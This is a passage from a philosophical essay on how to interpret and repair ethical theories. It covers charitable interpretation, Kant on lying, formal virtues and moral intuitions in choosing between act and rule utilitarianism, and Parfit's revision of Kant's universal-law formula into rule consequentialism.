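Stern considers the possibility that such interpreters don't much mind what Nietzsche himself thought, and use "Nietzsche" as the name of a zone of thought to which anyone may add later ideas. He wonders why they don't present these ideas as their own. If it is because they don't believe them, he finds the project even odder, since by their own standards the "best Nietzsche" is then neither the best philosophy nor the best account of Nietzsche.

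That seems too harsh if it applies to reconstructions of ethical theories in general, since a utilitarian may build the best Kantianism she can to test her own view. Stern grants that an invented opponent may be productive, and asks only that the inventor keep it distinct from the historical person.

In *More Modesty, Less Charity*, Janaway discusses an extreme form of charitable interpretation that Nadeem Hussain named "hyper-charity", the principle that if something is true, Nietzsche believed it. Nobody accepts this principle when it is stated outright, but Hussain thinks people sometimes write as though they did. Janaway answers with the example of Kant, who wrongly believed that Newtonian physics was all there is to physics.

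Choosing the best reading can also reward vagueness. Stern imagines one philosopher whose paper allows a single interpretation and another whose paper allows a hundred. If just one of the hundred is better than the clear paper's only meaning, the vague paper counts as better. Comparing whole theories by their best versions can create a similar problem. Philosophers have produced many versions of utilitarianism, so the best of them may look stronger than a neglected theory with only one version, just because more people have worked on utilitarianism.

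### Presenting a labelled range

Stern's remedy in *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?* is honest labelling. Stern imagines two books about Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century defender of women's rights. One reports what she thought, and the other openly adapts her ideas for contemporary feminist theory. Stern would want to read both, but can't imagine anyone wanting the adaptation to be presented as a report of what she thought.

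In his 1984 essay *The historiography of philosophy*, Richard Rorty explains that analytic philosophers reconstruct the arguments of great dead philosophers in the hope of treating them as colleagues with whom they can exchange views. According to *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014), a blogger's summary of the essay, he thought the choice between this approach and historical reconstruction was a false dilemma because we need both.

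For Kant on lying, a labelled range might look like this.

| Version | Where it comes from | What the householder may do | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Kant's 1797 essay | Keep silent if he can, but never lie | Most people think he ought to lie |
| Open refusal | Fichte | Tell the murderer that he is owed no answer | The refusal may give the friend away |
| Right to the truth | Kant's ethics with Constant's idea added | Lie, because the murderer has no right to the truth | Kant thought any lie weakens trust in declarations |
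| Two-level theory | Korsgaard's modification of Kant | Lie to a murderer who hides his purpose | It protects an honest murderer better than a deceitful one |

Even this small table isn't neutral. Most people's approval of lying to the murderer counts against the ban on lying only if their opinion is evidence, and a strict Kantian would deny that it is. But without the last column, beginners would have four theories and no idea why anyone moved from one to another.

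Selecting which versions to list also depends on judgements of plausibility. The table omits a Kantianism that permits lies only on Tuesdays because it is silly. An author could include only versions that some philosopher has published and defended, but then editors, referees and earlier readers would be making the selection. Adding three more modern theories that permit the lie would make the ban look eccentric, even if every statement in the table were true. The order of the versions may matter too, as the order of trolley cases did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

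An author who reported only what Kant wrote would avoid choosing among modern versions, but would still have to interpret him. Maudemarie Clark, whom Janaway quotes, argued in 1990 that interpreters need their own standards of what is true or reasonable even to decide which passages to use as evidence. Stern agrees that a purely neutral reading is probably impossible. Janaway replies that interpreters may adopt Clark's approach but don't have to. Kant's case supports Janaway, because although it takes judgement to see that the *Doctrine of Virtue* and the lectures on education are relevant to the essay about lying, a reader can make that judgement without an opinion on whether Kant was right.

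The most serious difficulty is that some readers have to decide what to do. Suppose a woman who accepts Kant's ethics is hiding a refugee, and the police come to her door. A historical report will tell her what Kant would have advised, but she wants to know whether his principles, in their most defensible form, forbid her to lie.

In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens calls charity egocentric when it makes an argument strong from the interpreter's point of view, and emic when it shows why the argument seems strong to the person who gave it. Egocentric charity can distort the argument, as Melamed fears. But an interpreter who uses only emic charity, even if they report the argument accurately, treats it as information about the arguer and never considers whether it is a reason to believe or do anything. Stevens recommends combining the two, for example by first learning how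 the argument looks to the arguer and then asking whether it could also be a reason for oneself. If the argument would have to be distorted to be such a reason, the interpreter has found an objection to it.

Stevens writes about arguments between living people and sets aside private reading of Kant or Hume. But the woman with the refugee has much the same need, because she wants to treat Kant's reasons as possible reasons for her.

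A list of versions alone won't meet that need, but an adviser can help her without calling one version the strongest. The adviser might say, "If you are certain that you may lie to save a life, Korsgaard's version lets you keep that conviction and much of Kant. If you are more certain that you owe it to yourself never to lie, Kant's own version fits better." In each sentence the adviser ranks the versions by a stated judgement, and the woman decides whether she holds it.

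This kind of advice respects Melamed's and Stern's demand that we not credit authors with our own improvements, which none of the replies refutes. People who need a better theory than Kant's can have one under another name. But the broader claim that nobody should rank versions at all is wrong, because a reader who must act needs some ranking, and an author who lists versions has already begun to rank them by leaving some out.

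Conditional advice becomes unwieldy when versions differ on many points. Just five yes-or-no questions about utilitarianism, such as whether a sheriff may frame an innocent man, have 32 possible combinations of answers, more than any textbook will go through. An author could shorten the list by dropping any version that is worse than another regardless of the reader's intuitions, as Mill's argument for the general happiness was worse than Sidgwick's.

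## Whether versions can be ranked without appeal to intuitions

If authors could drop enough versions in this way, nobody's moral intuitions would have to decide the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) describes several qualities that philosophers look for in a moral theory, including consistency, simplicity, explanatory depth, applicability and accuracy. A moral theory is accurate if it agrees with our considered judgements, so judging accuracy still relies on intuitions. The other qualities are formal virtues.

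### What the formal virtues can exclude

Consistency excludes theories that condemn whatever a person does. A Kantianism with two absolute duties, never to lie and never to let an innocent person die when one could save him, would fail this test, because a householder who can't avoid answering the murderer must break one of them. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the British philosopher R. M. Hare compared someone caught between simple, inviolable principles to a rat in an insoluble maze. But Kant's own ban on lying passes the test, as do Korsgaard's theory and both act and rule utilitarianism.

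Michael Huemer proposes some stricter formal requirements in *Revisionary Intuitionism*. One is that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must have the same moral status, so no version can allow me to lie but forbid you to lie in exactly the same circumstances. Another is that adding something valuable to a situation, without making anything already in it worse, makes the situation better.

The second requirement seems to count against average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average happiness, whereas total utilitarianism aims for the largest sum. Suppose ten people each have a happiness of 10, and we could add ten more people with happy lives at level 6 without making anyone worse off. The total would rise from 100 to 160, but the average would fall from 10 to 8, so an average utilitarian must say this makes things worse. She can reply that a life below the average isn't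 a valuable addition. Whether she is right is a moral question that can't be settled by the formal requirement.

Simplicity counts against clauses added to a theory only to escape a counterexample. We could add "except to murderers" to Kant's ban on lying and satisfy most people, but nothing else in the theory would explain the exception. Korsgaard's two levels also make Kant's ethics more complicated, though she gives a reason for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the preference for simple accounts has led philosophers away from theories with several basic values, even though such theories fit moral intuitions best.

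Brad Hooker (2018), in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, uses a related virtue, coherence, to break ties. A list of separate duties, such as keeping promises and not harming the innocent, can probably match our intuitions as well as any theory could. If a single principle matched them equally well and also explained the duties, Hooker would consider it more coherent. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which is better when the single principle matches our intuitions slightly less well.

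Definite verdicts count in a theory's favour because people need to know what to do. A theory that told them only to be reasonable would not give such verdicts, and critics make a milder complaint of the same kind about virtue ethics. But a verdict can be definite without being usable. If the right act is whichever one actually has the best consequences, every act is definitely right or wrong, but often nobody can tell which at the time. Hooker adds that people need judgement to apply any moral theory, so no version fully meets this standard.

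A theory that tells us to produce as much misery as possible is as simple and consistent as utilitarianism and gives a verdict in all the same cases, so even together these virtues can't rule it out. Nobody would call it a version of utilitarianism, but it is wrong because misery is bad, and we can't learn that from a theory's form.

### Why they do not settle the choice between act and rule utilitarianism

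Hooker can state the basic principle of act consequentialism or rule consequentialism in a sentence, and the two theories largely agree about how people should make everyday decisions. Act consequentialists seldom want people to calculate the consequences of each decision, because people lack information and make mistakes. They usually recommend keeping promises, telling the truth and not even considering theft. Apart from rare cases like the sheriff's, they differ from rule consequentialists mainly in how they explain why an act is wrong.

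A traditional act consequentialist explains why someone was wrong to break a promise by mentioning only the value lost, and some would call this shorter explanation deeper. A rule consequentialist mentions the rule against breaking promises, and so keeps our ordinary moral concepts. Hooker calls traditional act consequentialism the more "conceptually revisionary" of the two, which is a fault only if our ordinary concepts deserve some trust.

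Logic does exclude one kind of rule utilitarianism as a separate option. If rules can be as specific as we like, then whenever breaking a rule would do more good, we can improve it by adding an exception for that case, until the rules require exactly what act utilitarianism requires. Hare and the philosopher David Lyons both pointed out that such a theory is in effect act utilitarianism. Hooker's version avoids this because he counts the effort of teaching a complicated code against it.

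The remaining choice means weighing one formal virtue against another. Act utilitarianism is arguably simpler, because it has no code of rules between the principle and the act. Rule utilitarianism is easier to apply once someone has worked out the code. A person who mainly wants a theory to explain what makes acts right will probably care more about simplicity, and one who wants it to guide people will probably care more about ease of use.

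Taste may also affect the choice. In a dissertation on how philosophers evaluate theories, Bryson (2017) argues, partly on the basis of an analysis of simplicity, that judgements of beauty are a justified part of the process. Such judgements needn't be about right and wrong, so a Kantian and a utilitarian could agree on them. But they still depend on the person judging, and two careful people could give the same theory different formal scores.

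### The case against intuitions about cases

Some utilitarians argue that intuitions about cases are poor evidence, so it hardly matters if a theory conflicts with them. Peter Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) bases this argument on psychology and evolution. Singer describes a study in which Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, then remembered that the story ruled these out, and many ended by saying they just knew it was wrong. Their judgement evidently didn't depend on the reasons they gave.

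Singer then discusses the trolley problem, drawing on a study in which Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than impersonal ones, such as whether to throw a switch. The minority who approved of direct harm to save more people took longer to answer than those who condemned it. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups in which violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, so we have inherited a strong reaction against it, whereas switches that divert trolleys are too recent to have had this effect. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that there is probably no principle that justifies judging the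 two cases differently.

Singer also rejects the comparison between moral intuitions and scientific data. A scientific theory has to explain what people observe, but a moral theory tells us what we ought to do. It could conflict with all our common intuitions and still be better than its rivals. If he is right, philosophers who prefer rule utilitarianism because it fits our intuitions about sheriffs and promises have chosen it for a bad reason.

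Singer calls the brain-scan results preliminary and accepts that they can't prove any moral view by themselves. The slower answers suggest that some people overcame an emotional reaction, but not that they were right to. His explanation also fits the footbridge case better than the sheriff case. Framing an innocent man is about as impersonal as throwing a switch, yet most people condemn it. Singer could appeal instead to his account of how ideas of fairness and desert grew out of exchanges of favours, such as monkeys picking parasites off each other, but such exchanges are very different from criminal trials.

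Hare explains the intuition about the sheriff without relying on evolution. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles we learned growing up and feel guilty when we break them. At the critical level, we choose which principles to teach and decide what to do when they conflict. An "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses would need only critical thinking, while a "prole" incapable of it would have to take his principles from other people. We are all partly like both.

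In one of Hare's examples, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in a trunk, and a border guard asks what is in it. He is sure he ought to lie, but he feels guilty when he does, and thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. His guilt comes from a good moral education and doesn't show that the lie is wrong.

He treats our horror at the sheriff the same way. It is good to bring people up to feel it, because in ordinary cases it leads them to act well. But the feeling was never suited to the philosopher's imagined case, in which the sheriff somehow knows that nobody will ever discover the truth. A rule can be worth keeping even if it sometimes gives bad results. If seat belts reduced the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increased it in 5%, we should still wear them.

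Hare concludes that both kinds of utilitarianism have a place, with general rules at the intuitive level and act utilitarianism at the critical level. But he says the right act is whatever the archangel would choose, so if framing the man really would be best, the sheriff should do it. Hare has shown that utilitarians can explain why decent people recoil from this verdict, but not that those people are mistaken. A Kantian can say they recoil because they see that the sheriff is using the man merely as a means.

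Hare argues that critical thinking must be utilitarian, using only the logic of moral words and no moral intuitions. If I say that someone ought to do something, I must be willing to say the same about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which I am one of the other people involved. I will therefore accept only a judgement that does the best overall for everyone.

If Hare's argument worked, we could rank ethical theories by analysing the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* reports that many doubted that merely prescribing for everyone could commit a speaker to such a distinctive theory. I may have to imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo before I prescribe what should happen to men like him, but it is unclear why logic alone requires me to give his wish to win the same weight as anyone else's equally strong wish.

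### Huemer's way of choosing among intuitions

Huemer thinks that all moral knowledge ultimately comes from intuition, but that some intuitions are much more reliable than others. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together and setting aside those that few people share or that are specific to one's own culture. He also distrusts intuitions that favour oneself or behaviour that helps people reproduce.

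He explains why it matters that intuitions fit together with the example of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same license plate number for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses must be wrong, but the shared number is probably right, because two witnesses are very unlikely to have agreed by chance. In the same way, a minority of sound intuitions might stand out because they support one another. As with Condorcet's majority, this works only if the intuitions are independent.

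Huemer also compares intuitions by how general they are. Emotion and culture can easily distort intuitions about particular cases. Intuitions about abstract principles are less vulnerable to these influences, but people tend to accept such principles after thinking only of typical examples. For instance, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds obvious but fails when two assassins, Lefty and Righty, fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and causes his death, but Righty's would have killed him anyway.

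"Lying is always wrong" seems to be a principle of middling generality, and such principles are open to both kinds of error. Parents teach it to children, and people who accept it are probably not thinking of murderers. Someone might also distrust the intuition that the householder may lie to protect his friend, because natural selection could have favoured loyalty to friends. We can check this by imagining that he is hiding a stranger. Most people would presumably still want him to lie, so the intuition doesn't depend much on friendship.

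Huemer trusts formal intuitions most, and he suggests how they might count against a common moral belief. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways for a slightly greater benefit to another. Suppose one act would reduce Ann's well-being by 1 unit and raise Ben's by 2, and another would reduce Ben's by 1 and raise Ann's by 2. These people might condemn each act, but doing both would leave Ann and Ben each 1 unit better off. This is a problem for anyone who also thinks that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. One could reject that principle, or say that neither act is a wrongful harm when we do both, and Huemer leaves the matter open. He grants that formal intuitions can't generate a whole ethical theory.

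### Intuitions behind principles

Utilitarian principles also seem to need intuitions. Singer considers the objection that "five deaths are worse than one" is itself an intuition. He replies that it may be a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's. He doubts that it comes from our evolutionary past, because natural selection gives us little reason to care about strangers as such. But he admits that separating judgements with a rational basis from those we owe to evolution and culture is a large and difficult task. He blames centuries of Christianity for some of our intuitions about suicide and euthanasia, but Christianity may also have helped persuade people that everyone's good matters equally.

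Singer's rational intuitions also don't favour act over rule utilitarianism. Hooker can agree that five deaths are worse than one and that everyone's good matters equally. Act utilitarianism requires the further claim that the right act is always the one with the best results, which Hooker denies.

In his part of *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart rejects Sidgwick's belief that we can know utilitarian principles by intellectual intuition, and assumes instead that moral judgements don't state facts. In *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, Galan Tames (2018) argues that this kind of disagreement makes little difference to how people defend their theories, since they appeal to the same things whether they call their starting points truths, beliefs or attitudes.

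Some arguments for demanding principles also use intuitions about cases. Elizabeth Harman's *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out that Singer's argument for famine relief relies on the claim that a passer-by ought to save a drowning child even if doing so muddies their suit. In a footnote, Galan Tames reports Singer's reply that the example only illustrates his principle and doesn't justify it. That may be true of Singer's own reasoning, but many readers surely accept the principle because of the example.

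Galan Tames thinks we should give intuitions about cases the same weight as intuitions about principles, other things being equal. The two can seem equally plausible, and we have no reason at the outset to think that intuitions about cases are systematically unreliable. The choice of weight can decide whether we accept a principle. For example, the intuition that it is wrong for a doctor to kidnap a passer-by and use his organs to save five patients is an objection to the principle that we should always do as much good as we can, unless we dismiss the intuition as biased.

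*Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues that extreme consequentialists, who think morality can require enormous sacrifices, beg the question against Hooker unless they can justify trusting intuitions less than he does. It finds a justification in experimental research, but still recommends giving intuitions a modest role and keeping reflective equilibrium, which Singer suggests abandoning.

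### How the judge and the weight affect a ranking

This example is purely illustrative, and its numbers are imaginary. Suppose a judge scores each version as follows:

score = a × (share of four case judgements matched) + (1 − a) × (formal score)

The weight a, from 0 to 1, measures how much the judge cares about intuitions about cases. Act utilitarianism has a formal score of 0.9 and rule utilitarianism 0.5. The table gives the verdicts of both versions and a common-sense judge on four cases.

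| Is it right to ... | Act utilitarianism | Rule utilitarianism | Common-sense judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie to the murderer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| give nothing to famine relief? | No | No | Yes |
| frame an innocent man to prevent a riot? | Yes | No | No |
| break a promise to do slightly more good? | Yes | No | No |

Act utilitarianism matches the common-sense judge on one of the four cases and rule utilitarianism on three. Act utilitarianism scores 0.9 − 0.65a and rule utilitarianism scores 0.5 + 0.25a, so act utilitarianism ranks first when a is below 4/9 and rule utilitarianism ranks first when a is above it. For example, act utilitarianism leads by 0.705 to 0.575 if a is 0.3, and rule utilitarianism leads by 0.65 to 0.51 if a is 0.6. Two people could agree about all four cases and both formal scores and still rank the versions differently because they chose different weights.

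A committed act utilitarian would give the answers in the act-utilitarian column, so act utilitarianism would match all four answers and rule utilitarianism would match two. Act utilitarianism would then score 0.9 + 0.1a and rule utilitarianism 0.5. Because act utilitarianism ranks first at every weight, arguing about how much intuitions should count would not change this judge's ranking.

The ranking also depends on the formal scores. Hooker might say that both theories deserve the same score because each has a single basic principle. The common-sense judge would then rank rule utilitarianism first as long as intuitions had any weight above zero.

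Screening out a suspect intuition can hurt a theory whose supporters reject that intuition. Act utilitarians reject the common-sense judgement about famine relief, and Huemer would distrust it because it lets people keep their money. If the common-sense judge drops that case, rule utilitarianism matches all three remaining judgements and act utilitarianism still matches only one. Rule utilitarianism then takes the lead once a passes 3/8, a lower threshold than before.

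Some rankings hold for every judge. The version of rule utilitarianism that sets no limit on how specific rules can be gives the same verdicts as act utilitarianism, so both match any judge's intuitions equally well. But it needs an endless code of rules to reach those verdicts, so it deserves a lower formal score. Every judge who gives the formal virtues any weight will therefore rank it below act utilitarianism, and a textbook author can leave it out. The author can't leave out act utilitarianism or Hooker's theory on these grounds, because each ranks first under some reasonable choice of judge and weight.

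## When a repaired theory is no longer the same theory

Few people would deny that act and rule utilitarianism are both versions of utilitarianism, but a philosopher who keeps repairing a theory may end up with something that its author and adherents would disown. The British philosopher Derek Parfit's repair of Kant is an ambitious recent example. It starts from the universal-law formula and arrives at rule consequentialism, the family of theories that includes Hooker's. Kant despised utilitarianism as he knew it, so either he misunderstood what his own principle implied or Parfit changed the principle.

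### Parfit's two revisions of the universal-law formula

Parfit's three lectures *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), which he later expanded into *On What Matters* (2011), treat the universal-law formula as a test of what we could rationally will. You imagine a world in which everyone accepts your maxim and acts on it, or one in which everyone believes such acts are permissible, and ask whether you could rationally choose that world. If you couldn't, it is wrong to act on the maxim. Parfit adds that you can't reject the world because the acts are wrong, since the test would then only repeat a belief you already had. You need some other reason, such as that the world would be worse for you.

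The formula handles overfishing well. One person's extra catch makes no perceptible difference to anyone, so an act utilitarian may see nothing wrong with it. But if everyone took extra, everyone would lose a great deal, including the person applying the test. That person therefore could not rationally will that everyone do so. Parfit says such cases count strongly in favour of Kant's formula, although Kant did not have them in mind.

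He then describes an egoist whose only policy is "Do whatever would be best for me." The egoist can't rationally will that everyone adopt this policy, because he would suffer from other people's egoism. The formula therefore implies that it is always wrong for him to act on it, even when he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit finds this unacceptable, so he first replaces maxims that are policies with what the person is intentionally doing, which here is saving a child to get a reward.

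This revision rests on the intuition that the egoist's rescue isn't wrong. It is hard to imagine anyone rejecting that intuition, and Parfit can also say that Kant would have agreed. Kant distinguished between acts that are contrary to duty and acts that merely lack moral worth because of their motive, and he would have put the rescue in the second category. So Kantians have a reason of their own to accept the change.

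The second revision addresses cases in which the formula permits wrongdoing. Parfit imagines a white hotel owner during segregation who turns away black guests. Every other owner nearby does the same, and he is happy for them to continue, so he can rationally will that everyone act as he does. Rich people who give nothing to the poor can also will that all rich people do likewise, since they will never need the money themselves. The formula tests an act by what would happen if everyone did it, but these people know that even then nobody would do it to them.

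To get around this problem, Thomas Nagel proposed that we imagine being in everyone else's position, Rawls that we imagine not knowing who we are, and T. M. Scanlon that we ask whether everyone, not just the person acting, could rationally will the maxim as a law. All three offered their proposals as readings of Kant, and Nagel and Rawls argued that Kant needed something of the kind to escape serious objections. Parfit replies that even the greatest philosophers can overlook objections. Kant stated the formula in nearly twenty ways, and in none of them did he mention what everyone could will. Parfit therefore treats the proposals as revisions, which is the honest labelling that Stern asks for.

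Parfit adopts a form of Scanlon's proposal. Under the revised formula, we ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. A black traveller could not rationally will a principle that allows hotels to turn her away, so the hotel owner now fails the test. As before, an intuition about a case showed that the formula needed repair, and Parfit finds some support for the repair in Kant. He suggests that Kant left out what everyone could will only because he assumed it would always be the same as what each person could will.

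No decent reader will side with the hotel owner, so relying on intuition here does little harm. Lying is more contentious. Parfit applies Kant's argument against false promises to a German civilian who lies to the police during the Second World War to help Jews escape. The lie works only because most people think it wrong to lie to the police. If everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would stop believing what civilians told them, so by Kant's argument the civilian acts wrongly too. Parfit says that such lies are clearly justified and rejects the argument. Nearly everyone will agree with him, but he admits that Kant might have accepted the conclusion. A strict Kantian could say that the argument is sound and that Parfit rejected it because he disliked its conclusion.

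### From the revised formula to rule consequentialism

Allan Gibbard's review of *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books retells a simple example of Parfit's main argument. Five girls are stranded on one rock and a sixth girl on another, and you have time to save only the five or the one. Each girl could rationally will that you save her. The sixth girl could also rationally will that you save the other five, though she isn't rationally required to. But none of the five could rationally will that she and the other four die so that the sixth can live. Saving the five is therefore the only choice all six could rationally will.

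In the general argument, each person imagines having the power to choose the moral principles that everyone will accept. It goes as follows.

1. We ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. People who know the relevant facts could rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.
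4. There are no other principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose.
5. So we ought to act on the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.

Step 1 is the revised formula and step 5 is rule consequentialism. Parfit uses "best" to mean what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. This can include a fair distribution as well as happiness, so the conclusion isn't utilitarian.

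Step 3 looks doubtful because any set of principles will be bad for somebody. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue, who will die young, along with the people she loves, if everyone accepts the best principles. If everyone accepts much worse ones, several million other people will die young. Parfit thinks Blue would have sufficient reason to choose the best principles even if she need give a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the weight she gives her own. She could also rationally refuse, but the argument requires only that she could rationally accept. Step 4 relies on the fact that a much worse set of principles would also be bad for particular people, who would have both personal and impartial reasons to reject it.

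Parfit tells the choosers to set aside their beliefs about which acts are wrong, so moral intuitions play no direct part in these steps. This is a strength of the argument, since he did not adjust the formula case by case until it gave the verdicts of rule consequentialism.

The argument does depend on Parfit's view that we have reason to care about strangers whether or not we want to. He accepts that step 3 fails if all our reasons come from our desires or our own interests. In the introduction to a collection of essays on the book, Jussi Suikkanen (2009) explains why Parfit rejects the theory that our reasons come from our desires. A fully informed person might have no desire to avoid a future of pure agony, and Parfit thinks it obvious that this person would still have a reason to avoid it. That judgment is also an intuition, though about reasons rather than right and wrong.

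Suikkanen also describes a counterexample by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, in which a demon will punish everyone if they accept some valid moral principle. Nobody could rationally will that everyone accept the principle, so the revised formula implies that we would be wrong to follow it. A defender could add a clause about demons, but would again be using a verdict on a case to repair the formula.

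If the argument works, it also helps rule consequentialists answer Smart's charge of rule worship. Parfit can say that breaking the rule is wrong because it violates principles everyone could rationally will, without claiming that only good results ultimately matter.

Parfit makes similar repairs to Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, which says that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon doesn't let people reject a principle because of how many of them it burdens. Parfit disagrees, and imagines a principle that tells doctors to give one person twenty more years of life when they could give a thousand other people five more years each. The thousand would lose a total of 5,000 years, and he thinks they could reasonably object. He also wants to allow objections to an energy policy that would lower the quality of life in future centuries, even if no particular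 person would be worse off because a different policy would have led to different people being born.

Parfit argues that with these changes, contractualism supports rule consequentialism too. He calls the combined view the Triple Theory and, according to The New York Review of Books, also "Kantian rule consequentialism". He compares Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

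In *Responses*, a 2017 set of replies to critics, Parfit says that we have strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but does not say that we ought to. He adds that we could justifiably reject it if its implications conflicted too often with "our intuitions". Intuitions about cases therefore initially shape the theory and can later justify rejecting it. Parfit does not say whose intuitions these are, but they can hardly be those of a strict Kantian who thinks the German civilian should have told the truth.

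### The objections of Wood, Herman and Morgan

Allen Wood, a leading interpreter of Kant, thinks Parfit's method is wrong from the start. According to *Kantian Ethics*, Birondo's (2008) review of Wood's book of the same name, Wood opposes treating the universal-law formula as a criterion that philosophers test with ingenious counterexamples. He says this approach "could hardly get Kant's conception of ethical theory more wrong even if it tried". On Wood's account, Kant's arguments for the formulas start from what we are committed to simply by having ends and acting on them, and do not rely on intuitions. If so, a mismatch between a Kantian principle and most people's verdict on a runaway trolley would be no reason to amend the principle.

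Wood also distrusts the cases. According to Gibbard, Wood complains that lifeboat examples leave out the social and institutional facts on which we formed our moral intuitions. In Wood's view, they also encourage us to assume that value belongs mainly to states of affairs, because they exclude people's rights and entitlements by stipulation. Parfit answers that most philosophers who use trolley problems, such as Philippa Foot, Judith Thomson and Frances Kamm, do so to argue against consequentialism. This is a good answer to the charge that the examples favour one side, but it doesn't show that a Kantian theory has to fit our verdicts on them.

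Parfit points out that Susan Wolf makes the opposite complaint, that he should rely more on intuitions about particular cases and less on general principles. He replies that the two objections can't both be justified, and that moral thinking needs both cases and principles. That seems right as advice about ethics, but Wood could accept it and still say that someone who works this way is not doing Kantian ethics.

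Other Kantians are happier with trolley cases than Wood is. Kleingeld, in *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, tries to show that the ban on using people merely as means can explain the moral difference between diverting a trolley and pushing someone off a footbridge. Kahn, in *Kantian Trolleyology*, discusses a less familiar approach by Paul Guyer. Kant told students that it might have been permissible for the Roman leader Cato to kill himself to encourage the Romans to defend their freedom. Guyer takes this to suggest that the freely chosen destruction of one free being to save many more may be permissible, or even mandatory. Kantians evidently disagree about what trolley cases show and whether they matter to Kantian ethics.

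Gibbard quotes Barbara Herman, another leading Kantian, as objecting to a "mismatch of methods" between Kant and Parfit. Gibbard explains that for Kant, acting morally means being consistent in deciding what to do, and wrong acts are wrong because they are incoherent, as when people make exceptions for themselves. Parfit instead asks which principles people have sufficient reason to choose. He agrees with Herman that the methods differ, but argues that his theory is still Kantian because it refines Kant's own insights, even if they are not the ones Kant considered fundamental, which Parfit thinks are mistaken.

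Morgan (2009) denies even this much, arguing that Parfit significantly misrepresents Kant's project and that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to consequentialism. In Suikkanen's summary of the argument, Kant thinks someone fails to will a maxim rationally when willing it would produce a contradiction in the will. For example, a person who wills that nobody ever help anyone wills something that would undermine her own freedom, and just having a will commits her to that freedom. Morgan finds similar contradictions in the cases Parfit used against Kant's formula, and concludes that the formula never needed Parfit's radical changes.

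If Morgan is right, both of Parfit's revisions are unnecessary, and the argument for rule consequentialism loses its first step. But Morgan defends the original formula partly by arguing that, properly understood, it gives acceptable answers in the cases that troubled Parfit. So Morgan seems to check Kant's theory against much the same verdicts as Parfit did. Morgan looks for these verdicts in Kant's idea of rational willing, while Parfit revises the formula until it produces them.

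Parfit's most general reply is to Simon Kirchin, who asked whether we should be content to "jettison" so much of three familiar theories to get a fairly simple and unified guide to action. Parfit accepts the word. Sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers and crew, and Parfit says he gave up Kant's policy maxims to save what is more valuable. Many Kantians had regretfully concluded that the universal-law formula could not work, and he claims to have made it work.

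This is a reasonable defence of making repairs, but people have to agree on which parts of the theory are inessential. Michael Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, lists much else that Parfit rejects, including Kant's theory of freedom, his judgements about lying, suicide and punishment, and his belief that the wicked deserve to suffer. Rosen also doubts that consent, which Parfit keeps, was ever central to Kant. English translations have Kant say that the victim of a lying promise cannot "agree to" it, but the verb he used was *einstimmen*. According to Rosen, this means agreeing as two watches agree, and Kant would have used *zustimmen* for giving consent.

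### Turning rival theories into consequentialism

Unlike Parfit's repairs, which change Kant's verdicts, consequentializing a theory changes only the reasons for its verdicts. The technique is to rank outcomes so that the ranking matches the rival theory. James Dreier argued in the 1990s that philosophers can represent even theories with strict prohibitions as forms of consequentialism, if they let the ranking of outcomes differ from one agent to another. Portmore later explained how to do this. You take whatever the rival theory says makes acts right or wrong, and treat it as something that makes outcomes better or worse.

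Suppose we want to restate Kant's ban on lying as a consequentialist rule. We could start by saying that lies make outcomes worse. But then I should tell one lie if it would stop two other people from lying. Kant would forbid this, so we say that, for me, an outcome in which I lie ranks below one in which two other people do. Telling one lie today might also save me from telling two next week. To forbid that as well, we say that, for me, now, an outcome in which I lie today ranks below one in which I lie twice later. The instruction "bring about the outcome that ranks highest" then forbids every lie that Kant forbade.

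A warning in Parfit's lectures applies to this procedure. If "the best outcome" just means the outcome that it would be right to produce, consequentialism becomes the claim that acts are right when they produce the outcomes it is right to produce. Nobody could deny this, and it doesn't help us decide what to do. Portmore tries to avoid the problem by ranking outcomes according to what the agent has most reason to want. The ranking then has some basis besides the verdicts, but someone still has to show that I have more reason to want to avoid telling a lie myself than to prevent two lies by other people. A Kantian would probably say that I have that reason because lying is wrong.

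### Three tests of whether a theory survives repair

One test of a theory's identity is whether the repaired version gives the same verdicts. By this test, the ranking that forbids every lie is still Kant's ethics, and Korsgaard's theory is not, because it permits some lies. Most philosophers would surely say the opposite. The test also implies that correcting any of a theory's verdicts produces a different theory, even though most repairs are meant to correct verdicts.

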